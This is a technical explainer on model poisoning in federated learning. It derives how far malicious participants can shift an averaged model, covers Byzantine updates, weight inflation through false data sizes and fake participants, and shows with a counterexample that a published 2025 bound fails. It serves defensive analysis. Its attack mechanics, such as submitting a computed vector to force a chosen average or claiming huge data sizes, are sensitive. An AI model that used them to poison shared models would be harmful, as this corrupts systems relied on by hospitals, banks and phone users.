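# How far malicious participants can shift an averaged model, and how the bound depends on their number

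## What exactly is being bounded?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the phones, banks or hospitals holding them. A central server keeps the model, participants train copies of it on their own data, and the server merges the copies. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and the standard method, federated averaging. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists uses including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk scoring at WeBank.

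The privacy of federated learning also makes it vulnerable. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) notes that the server controls neither the data that participants train on nor the updates they send. Some participants may want the model to fail. How far they can shift it depends partly on arithmetic, since averaging dilutes each participant's contribution, and several papers give mathematical bounds on the shift. These papers do not all bound the same thing, and some use one word for two things, so the definitions need care.

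### One round of training

The server starts each round by sending its current model, the global model, to a group of participants, often a random sample of those available. A model here is a list of numbers, its parameters. Each participant trains the model on its own data in a series of small steps. Each step moves the parameters a little against the gradient, the vector of rates at which the error grows as each parameter increases. After one or more passes through its data, the participant returns the changed model. The server averages the returned models to get the global model for the next round.

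Suppose N benign and A malicious participants contribute to a round, n = N + A in all. With equal weights,

new global model = (sum of the N benign models + sum of the A malicious models) / (N + A).

The malicious share, α, is then A/n. McMahan and colleagues instead give more weight to participants with more data. If participant i holds Dᵢ of the D training examples, its weight is pᵢ = Dᵢ/D, and

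new global model = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ,

where wᵢ is the model that participant i returns. The weights sum to one, a condition that Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, write into their general description of the method. When everyone holds the same amount of data the two formulas agree. They are alternatives, and combining them is a mistake: Aristodemou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning*, print a version with data-size weights and a further division by the number of participants. For four participants with equal data, that expression gives a quarter of the average.

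When participants have unequal weights, α has to mean the malicious participants' total weight, which can be far from their share of the headcount. For example, if three benign participants have 100 examples each and one malicious participant is credited with 300, the malicious participant is a quarter of the group but holds half the weight. The server can't easily check the number of examples because, as *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out, participants declare the sizes of their own data sets. A bound stated in numbers of attackers therefore assumes either equal weights or a cap on the weight one participant can claim.

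Many systems transmit updates instead of models, where an update is the returned model minus the global model that the participant received. This doesn't change how far the average can shift. Because the weights sum to one, the average of the models equals the old global model plus the average of the updates, and the old global model cancels when comparing two possible outcomes of the same round. Some servers multiply the averaged update by their own step size, which multiplies any shift by the same factor.

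### Perturbations and lengths

Even the smaller of the digit-recognition networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 199,210 parameters, but two parameters are enough to show the geometry. A model with two parameters is a point in the plane, such as (3, 2). The Euclidean length of a vector (a, b) is √(a² + b²), so (3, 4) has length 5. The distance between two models is the length of their difference. Each additional parameter just adds another square under the root.

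The perturbation, δ, is what a malicious participant sends minus what it would have sent if honest. Its largest allowed length is Δ. Some papers instead use delta for the share of participants who are malicious or for the update itself.

Suppose three benign participants return (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4), and a fourth participant is malicious. Its data are unlike the others', so honest training would have led it to (7, 2), but it sends (10, 6). The perturbation is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. With equal weights, the server's average is (4.75, 3).

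### Three quantities under one name

If the fourth participant had been honest, the average would have been (4, 2). The attack moved it by (0.75, 1), a distance of 1.25, which is a quarter of the perturbation's length because the attacker holds a quarter of the weight. This distance is the shift, which is the most natural meaning of "impact" and what a bound on the average should limit.

A different quantity is the distance between the attacker's model and the average. In the example, this is the distance from (10, 6) to (4.75, 3), about 6.05. Aristodemou and colleagues square this distance, average the squares over the attackers, and call the result the average disruption that malicious users cause to the global model. The label is misleading because an honest participant with unusual data can also be far from the average. If the fourth participant had honestly returned (7, 2), its model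 would still have been 3 away from the new average, giving a "disruption" of 9 with no attack.

A bound can also apply to the loss of performance, which is what users of the model notice. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures performance as risk, the expected error on fresh examples from each honest participant's data source, averaged over the honest participants. The harm is how far that risk exceeds the lowest attainable value. Shejwalkar and colleagues measure harm as percentage points of accuracy lost. Neither measure is proportional to the distance the parameters move. For example, suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own parameter and adds the results. If the second input is always zero, the second parameter can move any distance without changing any prediction.

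McMahan and colleagues give a less artificial example. They trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each model on a separate set of 600 images, and averaged each pair. When the two models started from the same random parameters, their average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. When they started from different parameters, the average was bad, although the individual models were about as good as in the first case. They warn that averaging networks of this kind can in principle produce an arbitrarily bad model. Federated averaging helps by starting all participants from a common model in each round, but a malicious participant need not return anything close to that model.

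### Moved from where?

The literature measures the shift from one of two baselines. The honest-behaviour baseline is the average that the server would have computed if the attackers had followed the rules, which is (4, 2) in the example. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this baseline. It defines the "Attack Effect on Parameter" as the global model that training would have produced if the malicious devices had behaved honestly, minus the actual global model, accumulated over all rounds so far.

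The benign-only baseline is the average without the attackers, which is (3, 2). Shejwalkar and colleagues measure distance from this point. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) and *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) also use this baseline, evaluating robust rules (medians, trimmed means and other replacements for the plain average) by how close their outputs are to the mean of the honest messages.

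The honest-behaviour average gives weight 1 − α to the benign participants' mean and weight α to the mean of what the attackers would honestly have sent. Its distance from the benign-only average is therefore α times the distance between those two means. Here the means are (3, 2) and (7, 2), which are 4 apart, and α is 1/4, so the gap between the baselines is 1. The gap would be zero if all honest models were identical, and it grows with heterogeneity, the degree to which honest participants' updates differ because their data differ.

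Three possible messages from the fourth participant show how much the choice matters:

| Message sent | Resulting average | Distance from honest-behaviour baseline | Distance from benign-only baseline | Distance from the sender's model to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2), honest | (4, 2) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 2) | (3, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 6) | (4.75, 3) | 1.25 | 2.02 | 6.05 |

In the middle row, the participant sends a copy of the benign mean and so withholds everything its own data could have taught the model. Measured against the benign-only baseline, the shift is zero. Whether the measured shift should be zero depends on who the attacker is. If the fourth participant is a hospital with patients unlike anyone else's, the model has lost useful information. If it is an intruder with no data, there is no honest message to compare with, and the best a defender could hope for is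 the average without it.

"Shift", without qualification, will mean distance from the honest-behaviour baseline. Adding the gap between the two baselines converts a bound against one into a bound against the other. Here that gives 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, which covers the 2.02 in the table. In the top row there is no perturbation, yet the benign-only distance is still 1. So for a plain average, a bound that falls to zero as the perturbations shrink to zero must use the honest-behaviour baseline, and a bound on the benign-only distance also needs a term for heterogeneity.

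### What the attacker may do

None of these distances is bounded unless the attacker is restricted. Raj P V and colleagues use the usual distinction between data poisoning, where the attacker alters training data, and model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the learning process or the model itself. For bounds, it helps to divide model poisoning further by whether the size of the attacker's message is limited.

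An attacker with no limit on what it can send is called a Byzantine participant. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume that such participants can send any vector, know everything the others send, and act together. They prove that a single one can make any weighted sum with non-zero weights equal any value it likes. Adding benign participants does not prevent this. A million of them reduce the attacker's weight to about a millionth, but the attacker can send a vector large enough to compensate. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues object that knowing everyone else's updates is unrealistic in a typical deployment. That is a fair objection to the claim that the attacker can hit a chosen target exactly, but the shift in a plain average is still unbounded, because pushing the average a long way in some direction takes no knowledge of the other updates.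 The risk is unbounded too, unless the error measure has a maximum.

A size-limited participant can also send any update it likes, up to a certain length. The simplest way to enforce the limit is for the server to shrink any update longer than a clipping threshold, C, to length C. The server must see individual updates to do this, but many systems deliberately prevent that with secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only the sum. *RoFL* (2021) instead has each participant prove that its encrypted update is within the limit, without revealing the update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) states precisely what such a system can guarantee. If the server follows the protocol and the numbers of malicious and disconnected participants stay below set thresholds, the result is always the sum of the inputs from honest participants who remain connected,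 plus some collection of vectors from the malicious ones that are within the limit. The limit can apply to a vector's Euclidean length or to the size of its largest entry, and malicious participants can send any vector that satisfies it.

For a given malicious share, the shift now has a finite limit, but this does not by itself limit the effect on the model's performance. *RoFL* reports that limits on update length make attacks much harder in practical settings but have limited effect on attacks that exploit a model's capacity to memorise.

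The data-corrupting participant is weaker still. It trains on false data but otherwise follows the protocol. Peng and colleagues study the case in which only the labels are false, as when someone marks spam as legitimate mail. They prove that the damage to the gradient is bounded for softmax regression, a model that turns weighted sums of an example's features into probabilities for K classes. For each class, the example contributes to the gradient its feature vector multiplied by the predicted probability of that class, minus one if the label names the class. That multiplier lies between −1 and 1 for any label, so a false label can change the gradient's direction but cannot make it larger than the features allow. When features are never negative, as with pixel values, the distance between a mislabelling participant's gradient and the benign participants' mean gradient is at most 2√K times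 the length of the longest average feature vector held by any participant. With ten classes, the factor 2√K is about 6.3. A participant that takes several local steps can move its model by at most the number of steps times the step size times the length of the longest possible gradient, so its update is also bounded.

Boudou and colleagues let the attacker invent its whole data set, including the features. The limit then has to come from assuming that no admissible example gives the error function a gradient longer than some constant. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can make it 50. Boudou and colleagues also require the attacker to fix its data before training begins, so it cannot react to what the other participants send.

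For neural networks, Peng and colleagues offer measurements instead of a proof. With ten participants, one of them mislabelling its data, the poisoned gradients stayed within a bounded distance of the benign mean throughout training. Any finite run has a largest distance, so its size is more informative than its existence. When each participant held images of a single class, the poisoned gradients were about as far from the benign mean as the honest ones were.

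Accuracy figures from Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that, under plain averaging, the damage can depend greatly on whether attackers corrupt their data or write their own updates. On FEMNIST, a handwritten-character dataset, corrupting the data of 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. When attackers could write their own updates, a tenth as many (0.01% of participants) lowered it to 73.4%, a loss five times as large.

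## How far can attackers move a plain average in one round?

In a round with equal weights, the benign participants send the same models whether or not the attackers behave honestly. Their terms therefore cancel when we subtract the honest-behaviour average from the actual one. The honest part of each attacker's message cancels too, which leaves only the perturbations:

actual average − honest-behaviour average = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_A) / n.

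By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than the total of their lengths. If no perturbation is longer than Δ, then

shift ≤ AΔ/n = αΔ.

This basic bound for plain averaging requires no assumptions about the model, the error function or the benign participants' data, and it doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It also holds for other measures of length, such as the size of a vector's largest entry, as long as Δ and the shift are measured the same way.

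The shift equals αΔ exactly when every perturbation has length Δ and they all point in the same direction. For example, suppose two of four participants are malicious and Δ is 5. If both perturbations are (3, 4), the shift is 2.5, which is the maximum. If they are the perpendicular vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), the shift is about 1.77. If they are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), they cancel and the average doesn't move. Since attackers can reach αΔ, nobody can prove a smaller bound from α and Δ alone.

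The same expression, αΔ, appears inside longer bounds. *FedLNS* (2026), which proposes a way to screen participants in federated language-model training, bounds the distance between the server's expected update direction and the true gradient. It assumes that neither the true gradient nor any malicious participant's direction is longer than some constant G. If the malicious participants who pass the screening hold a total weight μ, they contribute at most 2Gμ to the error, half from what they add and half from the part of the true gradient that their weight should have supplied. Two vectors of length at most G are at most 2G apart, so this is αΔ with α = μ and Δ = 2G. The bound has further terms for the benign participants' own deviations because the error is the distance from the true gradient, not from what honest behaviour would have produced.

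In all these formulas, n counts only the participants whose models enter the round's average. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor with more than 500,000 participants but used only 200 per round. With equal weights, a malicious participant in the sample would have a weight of 1/200, not 1/500,000. Attackers can also raise their share by replying quickly if the server selects more devices than it needs. In the algorithm that *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) gives for Google's system, the server selects 1.3 times as many devices as it needs and waits for the required number of updates. Suppose it selects 130 devices, 13 of them malicious, and averages the first 100 replies. If all 13 malicious devices are among those 100, their share rises from 10% to 13%.

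### Fewer attackers must each deviate more

Read in the other direction, the bound gives the effort that an attack requires. To produce a shift of size s, the lengths of the perturbations must add up to at least ns. The average length per attacker is therefore at least

s × n/A = s(1 + N/A).

With nine benign participants for every attacker, the attackers must deviate, on average, by at least ten times the shift they want. With equal numbers, twice the shift is enough. Aristodemou and colleagues use a different bound and also conclude that fewer attackers need more effort.

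The formula limits the attackers' average perturbation, so one attacker could make a very large change while the others make small ones. If no perturbation can be longer than Δ, shifting the average of n participants by s requires at least ns/Δ attackers. With 100 participants and Δ = 5, a shift of 1 requires at least 20 attackers.

### Replacing participants or adding new ones

The bound grows differently depending on how attackers are added. If someone takes over existing participants, the total n stays fixed and each takeover raises the maximum shift by Δ/n. If someone registers fake participants instead, the number of honest participants N stays fixed and n grows. The maximum shift is then AΔ/(N + A), which rises by less with each new attacker because each one also reduces the weight of earlier attackers in the average.

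The table compares attackers who join 90 benign participants with attackers who take over members of a group of 100.

| Attackers (A) | Maximum shift, joining 90 benign participants | Average perturbation needed for a shift s, when joining | Maximum shift, taking over members of a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10Δ | 10s | 0.10Δ |
| 30 | 0.25Δ | 4s | 0.30Δ |
| 90 | 0.50Δ | 2s | 0.90Δ |

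The two cases agree in the first row because both describe 10 attackers among 100 participants, but they diverge quickly after that. The first 10 fake participants raise the maximum shift by 0.10Δ, while going from 80 to 90 raises it by only about 0.03Δ. However many join, the maximum stays below Δ. A shift of s requires A ≥ Ns/(Δ − s) fake participants, so with 90 benign participants, a shift of Δ/4 takes at least 30.

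Adding participants could still be the stronger attack in practice, because the formula leaves out cost, and creating accounts may be much cheaper than taking over other people's devices.

Fake participants have no data of their own, so the benign-only average is a more natural baseline for them. The overall average's distance from it is the length of the sum of the attackers' deviations from the benign mean, divided by n. In the earlier example, the attacker's model (10, 6) was about 8.06 from the benign mean (3, 2), and a quarter of that is the 2.02 in the table. The table above therefore also applies to fake participants if Δ limits how far each one's model can be from the benign mean.

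### How much coordination matters

The maximum requires all the perturbations to point the same way. Suppose instead that each attacker picks its perturbation independently, with length Δ and a direction that averages out to zero. To find the squared length of the sum, add up the squared lengths of the perturbations and then add twice the dot product of every pair (the products of their matching entries, added together). Independence makes each dot product zero on average, so only the A squared lengths remain:

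average squared shift = AΔ²/n².

The typical shift, meaning the square root of this average, is √A × Δ/n. With 16 attackers among 100 participants, it is 0.04Δ, compared with 0.16Δ when all 16 push the same way. Quadrupling the number of attackers in a group of fixed size only doubles the typical shift.

Blanchard and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to honest errors. Averaging gradient estimates over a batch of examples divides their typical deviation by the square root of the batch size, which is why averaging works so well against random faults. If the malicious share stays at 16% while the group grows from 100 to 10,000, the typical shift from independent perturbations falls from 0.04Δ to 0.004Δ, but the coordinated maximum stays at 0.16Δ. Larger groups therefore protect against independent errors, but they help against coordinated attackers only if the malicious share falls.

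Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. The cosine of the angle between two perturbations measures how well they agree: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the average cosine over all pairs of attackers is c, the squared length of the sum is AΔ²(1 + (A − 1)c). Even a small c matters in a large group:

| Malicious participants | Independent (c = 0 on average) | Weak agreement (c = 0.1) | Same direction (c = 1) |
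|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 100 | 0.04Δ | 0.063Δ | 0.16Δ |
| 1,600 of 10,000 | 0.004Δ | 0.051Δ | 0.16Δ |

In the larger group, an agreement too weak to notice easily between any two attackers makes the shift about thirteen times as large as with none. Attackers can agree this much without communicating. Participants who mislabel their data in the same way, without knowing of each other, may well produce perturbations with something in common, and so may honest devices that share a fault. The square-root figure is safe only when there is good reason to believe that the perturbations are independent and average out to zero. With deliberate attackers there usually isn't, so the appropriate bound is αΔ.

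### What if there is no limit?

Without a limit on the perturbations, αΔ is infinite whenever there is at least one attacker, because one attacker among n can shift the average by any distance by sending a perturbation n times as long. Lemma 1 of Blanchard and colleagues is more general. It shows that one attacker can choose the exact result, not just the distance, for any linear combination with non-zero weights.

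Suppose the server computes F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ, where Vᵢ is the vector from participant i and the weights λᵢ are fixed and nonzero. By the lemma, a single Byzantine participant can make F equal any vector U.

To prove it, let participant n be the Byzantine one and write S for everything the others contribute, λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁. Then F = S + λₙVₙ. Because λₙ is not zero, the equation S + λₙVₙ = U has a solution, Vₙ = (U − S)/λₙ. A Byzantine participant knows S and may send any vector, so it can send this one. ∎

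In the earlier example, the three benign models add up to (9, 6). To make the average of all four models (100, 0), the attacker must submit (391, −6). This is about 384 away from the attacker's honest model, (7, 2), and it moves the average by about 96. The ratio is four, as the inverse bound requires for one attacker among four. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers go up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so they allow far larger ratios.

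The proof doesn't require the weights to be positive or to add up to one, so no choice of fixed non-zero weights prevents the attack. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server could cancel the attack by setting λₙ to zero, but it would first have to know which participant is Byzantine. The lemma doesn't apply when the server changes the weights in response to the vectors it receives, for example by shrinking long updates or using a robust rule.

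To hit U exactly, the attacker must also know S exactly. If the attacker has only an estimate of S, the result misses U by the error in that estimate, however far away U is. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that this error may be small late in training, when updates change little from one round to the next.

### The breakdown point of the mean

Statisticians knew about this weakness of averages long before federated learning. In "One Vote, One Value" (1907), Francis Galton considered juries assessing damages and committees choosing a sum of money. According to the chapter *Statistical Investigations* in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, he objected that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", and preferred the median, the middle estimate. His remark is literally true of an average with equal weights, since each participant's effect is its deviation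 divided by n.

The modern measure of this weakness is the breakdown point. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines it as the smallest fraction of a sample's n points that must change before the estimate can move arbitrarily far. For the mean, this fraction is 1/n, because changing one point is enough. Textbooks often give it as zero, its limit as n grows. For the median, it is about one half.

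Davies and Gather also show that about one half is the highest possible breakdown point for any translation-equivariant rule, meaning one whose output moves by v whenever every input moves by v. The mean and the median both have this property. The bound doesn't hold without this restriction, because a rule that always returns zero never breaks down, though it is useless.

Lemma 1 implies the 1/n result and adds that the attacker can control where the estimate goes, whereas breakdown requires only that the estimate can move arbitrarily far in some direction. In Huber's contamination model, another standard model from robust statistics, each observation comes from the intended distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. Loh shows in lecture notes that if the intended distribution has mean zero, the mean of the contaminated distribution is ε times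 the mean of the other distribution. As with αΔ, the error is the contaminated share multiplied by the size of the contamination, so it has no limit if the contamination can be arbitrarily large.

Davies and Gather note that prior knowledge of the range of possible values can raise the breakdown point to 1. A limit on perturbations has the same effect, because a finite Δ keeps the shift finite even if every participant is malicious. But in a group of 100 with 90 attackers, the average can still move by 0.90Δ, which may be far more than the model can tolerate.

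The breakdown point shows only whether a finite bound exists. Davies and Gather defend using infinity in the definition because replacing it with a large number would make the definition less simple. That seems reasonable for comparing rules, but someone running a federated system needs to know how far a given number of attackers can move the result. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) uses a bound on how far an estimate moves when m of its n data points are replaced. For a plain average with perturbations of at most Δ, the corresponding bound is mΔ/n.

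### Unequal weights and false data sizes

When the weights differ, the shift is the length of p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + p_Aδ_A, where pⱼ is the weight of attacker j. The triangle inequality again gives an upper bound of αΔ, where α is the attackers' total weight. If all attackers have the same Δ, ten who together hold 1% of the weight can shift the average less than one who holds 5%.

Attackers can often choose this weight. In Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, each participant reports a number of examples, which the server uses as the weight by default (Flower Labs, *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg*, 2025). NVFlare, NVIDIA's framework, takes the weight from the number of training steps recorded in each participant's result. In the algorithm from *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, the weight is the number of batches into which the device divides its data.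 The device multiplies its update by this number and returns both the product and the number.

In one of McMahan and colleagues' experiments, 100 participants held 600 images of digits each. Suppose 99 of them report this truthfully and the last reports 60,000. The last participant's weight is then 60,000/(99 × 600 + 60,000), or about 0.50, compared with 0.01 for an honest report. The maximum effect of its perturbation rises from 0.01Δ to about 0.50Δ, even though there is still only one attacker. To get a weight of 0.9, it would have to report 534,600 examples. Reporting a larger false number takes no more effort, so the participant can bring its weight as close to one as it likes.

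A false size can move the average even if the model that comes with it is honest. Suppose one attacker has a true weight q and obtains a weight p by exaggerating, while the others keep their relative weights. Let h be the model it would honestly have sent and b the others' weighted mean. Subtracting the honest-behaviour average from the actual one gives

pδ + (p − q)(h − b).

The first term is the perturbation multiplied by the attacker's new weight. The second comes from giving the attacker's own data too much influence, and it disappears only if the attacker reports its data size truthfully or its honest model equals the others' mean. In the four-participant example, all participants have the same amount of data, the benign mean is (3, 2) and the fourth participant's honest model is (7, 2). If the fourth participant sends that model but claims three times as much data as it has, its weight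 rises from 1/4 to 1/2 and the average moves from (4, 2) to (5, 2), a shift of 1 without any perturbation. αΔ alone is therefore enough only for attackers who report their sizes truthfully or can't influence their weights. For other attackers, the bound also needs the second term, which depends on heterogeneity.

*Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (2022) criticises many earlier analyses because they either assume a limit on the fraction of participants who are malicious and ignore differences in data size, or implicitly assume a limit on the malicious share of the total weight. The paper argues that the second assumption is unattainable in practice when participants can influence their own weights. It tested two attacks on models that predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays and models that recognise digits. In one attack, a single participant claimed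 to have 10 million examples, and in the other, 10% of participants claimed 1 million each. On the digit task, with 60,000 images divided among 100 participants, both attacks gave the attackers more than 99% of the total weight. When the server used the reported sizes unchanged, performance collapsed under plain averaging and under the robust rules tested.

The simplest remedy is to give every participant the same weight. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) do this in *FLAME* because a malicious participant could exaggerate its data size, and they note that earlier work often did the same. With equal weights, α is again the fraction of participants who are malicious, so attackers gain nothing by lying about their data size, though they can still gain by registering extra participants. However, in the Shakespeare experiments without attackers, ignoring data sizes reduced accuracy, especially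 when the server used a median.

A compromise is to cap the reported sizes. The 2022 paper uses the largest cap at which the biggest participants, up to a chosen fraction of the group, hold no more than a chosen share of the total weight. In its experiments, the fraction is 10% and the share is 50%. A 50% share suits rules such as the median, which can tolerate a malicious weight of just under one half, but it is very permissive for a plain average. In the example with 99 truthful participants and one who claims 60,000 examples, the cap would be 48,600. The ten largest participants would then hold exactly half the weight, and the attacker alone would hold 45%, so its perturbation could still move the average by up to 0.45Δ.

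The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. With the cap, training remained stable under the median and the trimmed mean, but plain averaging lost accuracy on the Shakespeare task when 10% of participants were malicious. On the digit task, plain averaging did better with equal weights than with capped sizes in all but one attack test, and in some tests training converged only with equal weights.

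## Does the 2025 bound based on the ratio of benign to malicious users hold?

The maximum shift of a plain average, αΔ, falls as benign participants become more numerous. Aristodemou and colleagues give a bound that goes the other way and grows with the ratio of benign to malicious participants, N/A. They define an attack's effectiveness as the attackers' mean squared distance from the global model, divided by the model's mean predictive confidence, c. Their bound is

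effectiveness ≤ (e²/c)(3N/A + 4),

where e, written ε in the paper, is what they call the expected perturbation.

The bound is false as stated. It can fail when attackers make up less than a fifth of the group, even if all honest models are identical. A different definition of e would make the bound hold in that case, but no measure of the perturbations alone can make it hold when honest participants return different models.

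Aristodemou and colleagues posted the preprint on 14 January 2025 and revised it the next day. The University of Bristol staff page for Dr Xiaolan Liu, a co-author, lists the work as published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. As of January 2026, the preprint's record linked to the journal version and showed no correction. This section uses the equation numbers from the revised preprint.

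### What the bound measures

Predictive confidence, c, is the probability that a classifier gives to its answer. With ten classes, the most probable one has a probability of at least 0.1, so c lies between 0.1 and 1, and dividing by it can raise the effectiveness at most tenfold. Because c cancels from both sides of the inequality, the bound holds exactly when the attackers' mean squared distance from the average is at most (3N/A + 4)e².

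This distance can shrink as the shift grows. Suppose that all honest models coincide and that every attacker adds the same perturbation δ. The average then moves by αδ towards the attackers, who remain (1 − α)δ away from it. If δ has length 1, one attacker among 100 moves the average by 0.01 and remains 0.99 away, while fifty attackers move it by 0.5 and remain 0.5 away. At equal confidence, the lone attacker's effectiveness is almost four times that of the fifty (0.98 against 0.25), although the fifty move the average fifty times as far.

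So even a correct upper bound on this quantity would not directly limit what attackers do to the average.

### The proof, step by step

Equations 16 and 17 state the definition and the bound. Equations 18 and 19 split the average into a benign sum and a malicious sum. Equations 20 to 23 then write each participant's model as the previous global model after one training step, with a perturbation added for each attacker. Equation 24 rearranges the result to isolate

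(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_A)/n,

the total perturbation divided by the number of participants. With equal weights, this is exactly the shift. The proof therefore arrives at the quantity of interest early on, and then uses it as an ingredient in a bound on something else.

Equations 20 to 23 also contain the extra division by the number of participants mentioned earlier, which makes the average n times too small. The proof later uses this shrunken vector as the model that honest training would have produced. Restoring the ordinary equal-weight average from Equation 3 of the same paper removes the error and makes the remaining steps easier to judge.

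Equation 25 requires the expected value of the total perturbation divided by n to be at least e, where e is above zero. (A vector can't be compared with a number, so the condition has to refer to the vector's length.) Aristodemou and colleagues want to exclude attacks that have no effect, and a lower limit does that. But they then use e in an upper bound, and a minimum size for the perturbation doesn't limit how large it can be. For example, if two of six participants each add a perturbation of 1 to otherwise identical models, the mean perturbation is 1/3, so e = 0.1 satisfies equation 25. The published limit on the squared distance is then 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, but the actual value is about 0.44.

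On the most generous reading, e is the length of the mean perturbation, with benign participants' perturbations counted as zero. This is the largest value equation 25 allows, so it makes the published limit as high as possible.

Equations 26 to 28 substitute the expanded average into the squared distance. For each attacker they arrive at the squared length of

w′ − wₐ + (mean perturbation),

where w′ is the average without any perturbations and wₐ is the attacker's model. The symbol wₐ has two meanings here. Inside the average it has to be the attacker's honest model, because the proof adds the perturbation separately. Outside, it has to be the model that the attacker actually sent, because the definition measures the distance to that one. If it meant the sent model in both places, the proof would count the perturbation twice.

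Equation 29 expands the square into three terms using a rule for the expected value of (X − Y)² that replaces the mean of XY with the product of the means of X and Y. This replacement is valid only when X and Y are uncorrelated, but an attacker's perturbation is usually correlated with its distance from the average. If all attackers send the same perturbation, there is no such correlation and the replacement introduces no error.

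Equation 30 replaces w′ − wₐ with δ. If all honest models are identical, the attacker sends w′ + δ, so the replacement should be −δ. Otherwise, it must also include the difference between the attacker's honest model and the honest average, which δ does not bound.

In equations 31 to 33, Aristodemou and colleagues express everything in terms of e by invoking a "property" that the mean of a square equals the square of the mean. This is true only of a quantity that never varies, but the perturbations are zero for benign participants and nonzero for attackers. If A of n participants have perturbations of length 1, all in the same direction, the mean of the squares is A/n and the square of the mean is A²/n². The replacement therefore makes the term too small by a factor of n/A, which is 6 for one attacker among six participants and 100 for one among a hundred.

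With identical honest models and identical perturbations, the exact value of each term is easy to work out:

| Term | Published proof | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the attacker's perturbation | (n/A)e² | (n/A)²e² |
| Cross term | +2(n/A)e² | −2(n/A)e² |
| Square of the mean perturbation | e² | e² |
| Total | (3N/A + 4)e² | (N/A)²e² |

In the 2025 bound, the wrong sign on the cross term makes the total too large, and confusing the two means makes it too small. When malicious users are common, the sign error is the larger of the two, so the bound holds, but only by luck. When they are rare, the other error is larger, so the bound is too small.

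### A counterexample

The following check is an original calculation. Five benign participants and one attacker train a model with a single parameter. If honest, all six would return 0, but the attacker returns 1. The average is 1/6, so the attacker is 5/6 away from it and the squared distance is 25/36. The mean perturbation is e = 1/6, so the published limit is (3 × 5 + 4)/36 = 19/36, which the squared distance exceeds.

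More generally, the bound fails in this setting whenever (N/A)² > 3N/A + 4. Writing x for N/A, this is x² − 3x − 4 > 0, which factors as (x − 4)(x + 1) > 0. Since x is never negative, the bound fails when x > 4, which means attackers make up less than one fifth of the group.

| Benign (N) | Malicious (A) | Mean perturbation (e) | Actual squared distance | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
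| 90 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

Every attacker in the table has a perturbation of length 1. As attackers become rarer, the actual squared distance rises towards 1 while the published limit falls towards 0. With one attacker among 100, the actual value is more than 30 times the limit. The limit also fails in small groups. Aristodemou and colleagues ran experiments with one, two and three attackers among six participants, and the limit fails for the case with one attacker.

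The bound holds in the bottom two rows only because the attackers all add the same perturbation. If the two attackers in the group of six add 10.3 and −9.7 instead, the mean perturbation is 0.6/6 = 0.1, so the published limit is again 0.1. But the attackers are now 10.2 and 9.8 away from the average, and their mean squared distance is about 100. Perturbations that nearly cancel barely move the average, however large they are, so no fixed multiple of the *mean* perturbation's size can be an upper bound on the attackers' distance from the average.

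### Can the bound be repaired?

The proof needs a measure of size that doesn't cancel. Let q² be the mean of the squared lengths of all n perturbations, again counting benign participants as zero. If honest models coincide, the attackers' mean squared distance from the average can't exceed the mean squared length of their own perturbations. (Subtracting the overall average reduces the total unless the perturbations add up to zero.) The attackers' mean is n/A times the mean over everyone, so

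mean squared distance ≤ (1 + N/A)q².

In the example with five benign participants and one attacker, q² is 1/6 and the limit is 1, which is above 25/36. The published formula would also hold with q in place of e, but its limit would be three to four times as high as this one. Aristodemou and colleagues may have meant something like q, since their last step treats e² as the mean of the squared perturbations, but equation 25 defines e differently.

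The factor 1 + N/A in the repaired version only converts an average over all participants into an average over the attackers. If no perturbation is longer than Δ, the mean squared distance is at most Δ², and the ratio disappears. So the bound's growth with N/A doesn't mean that attackers can do more when benign participants outnumber them.

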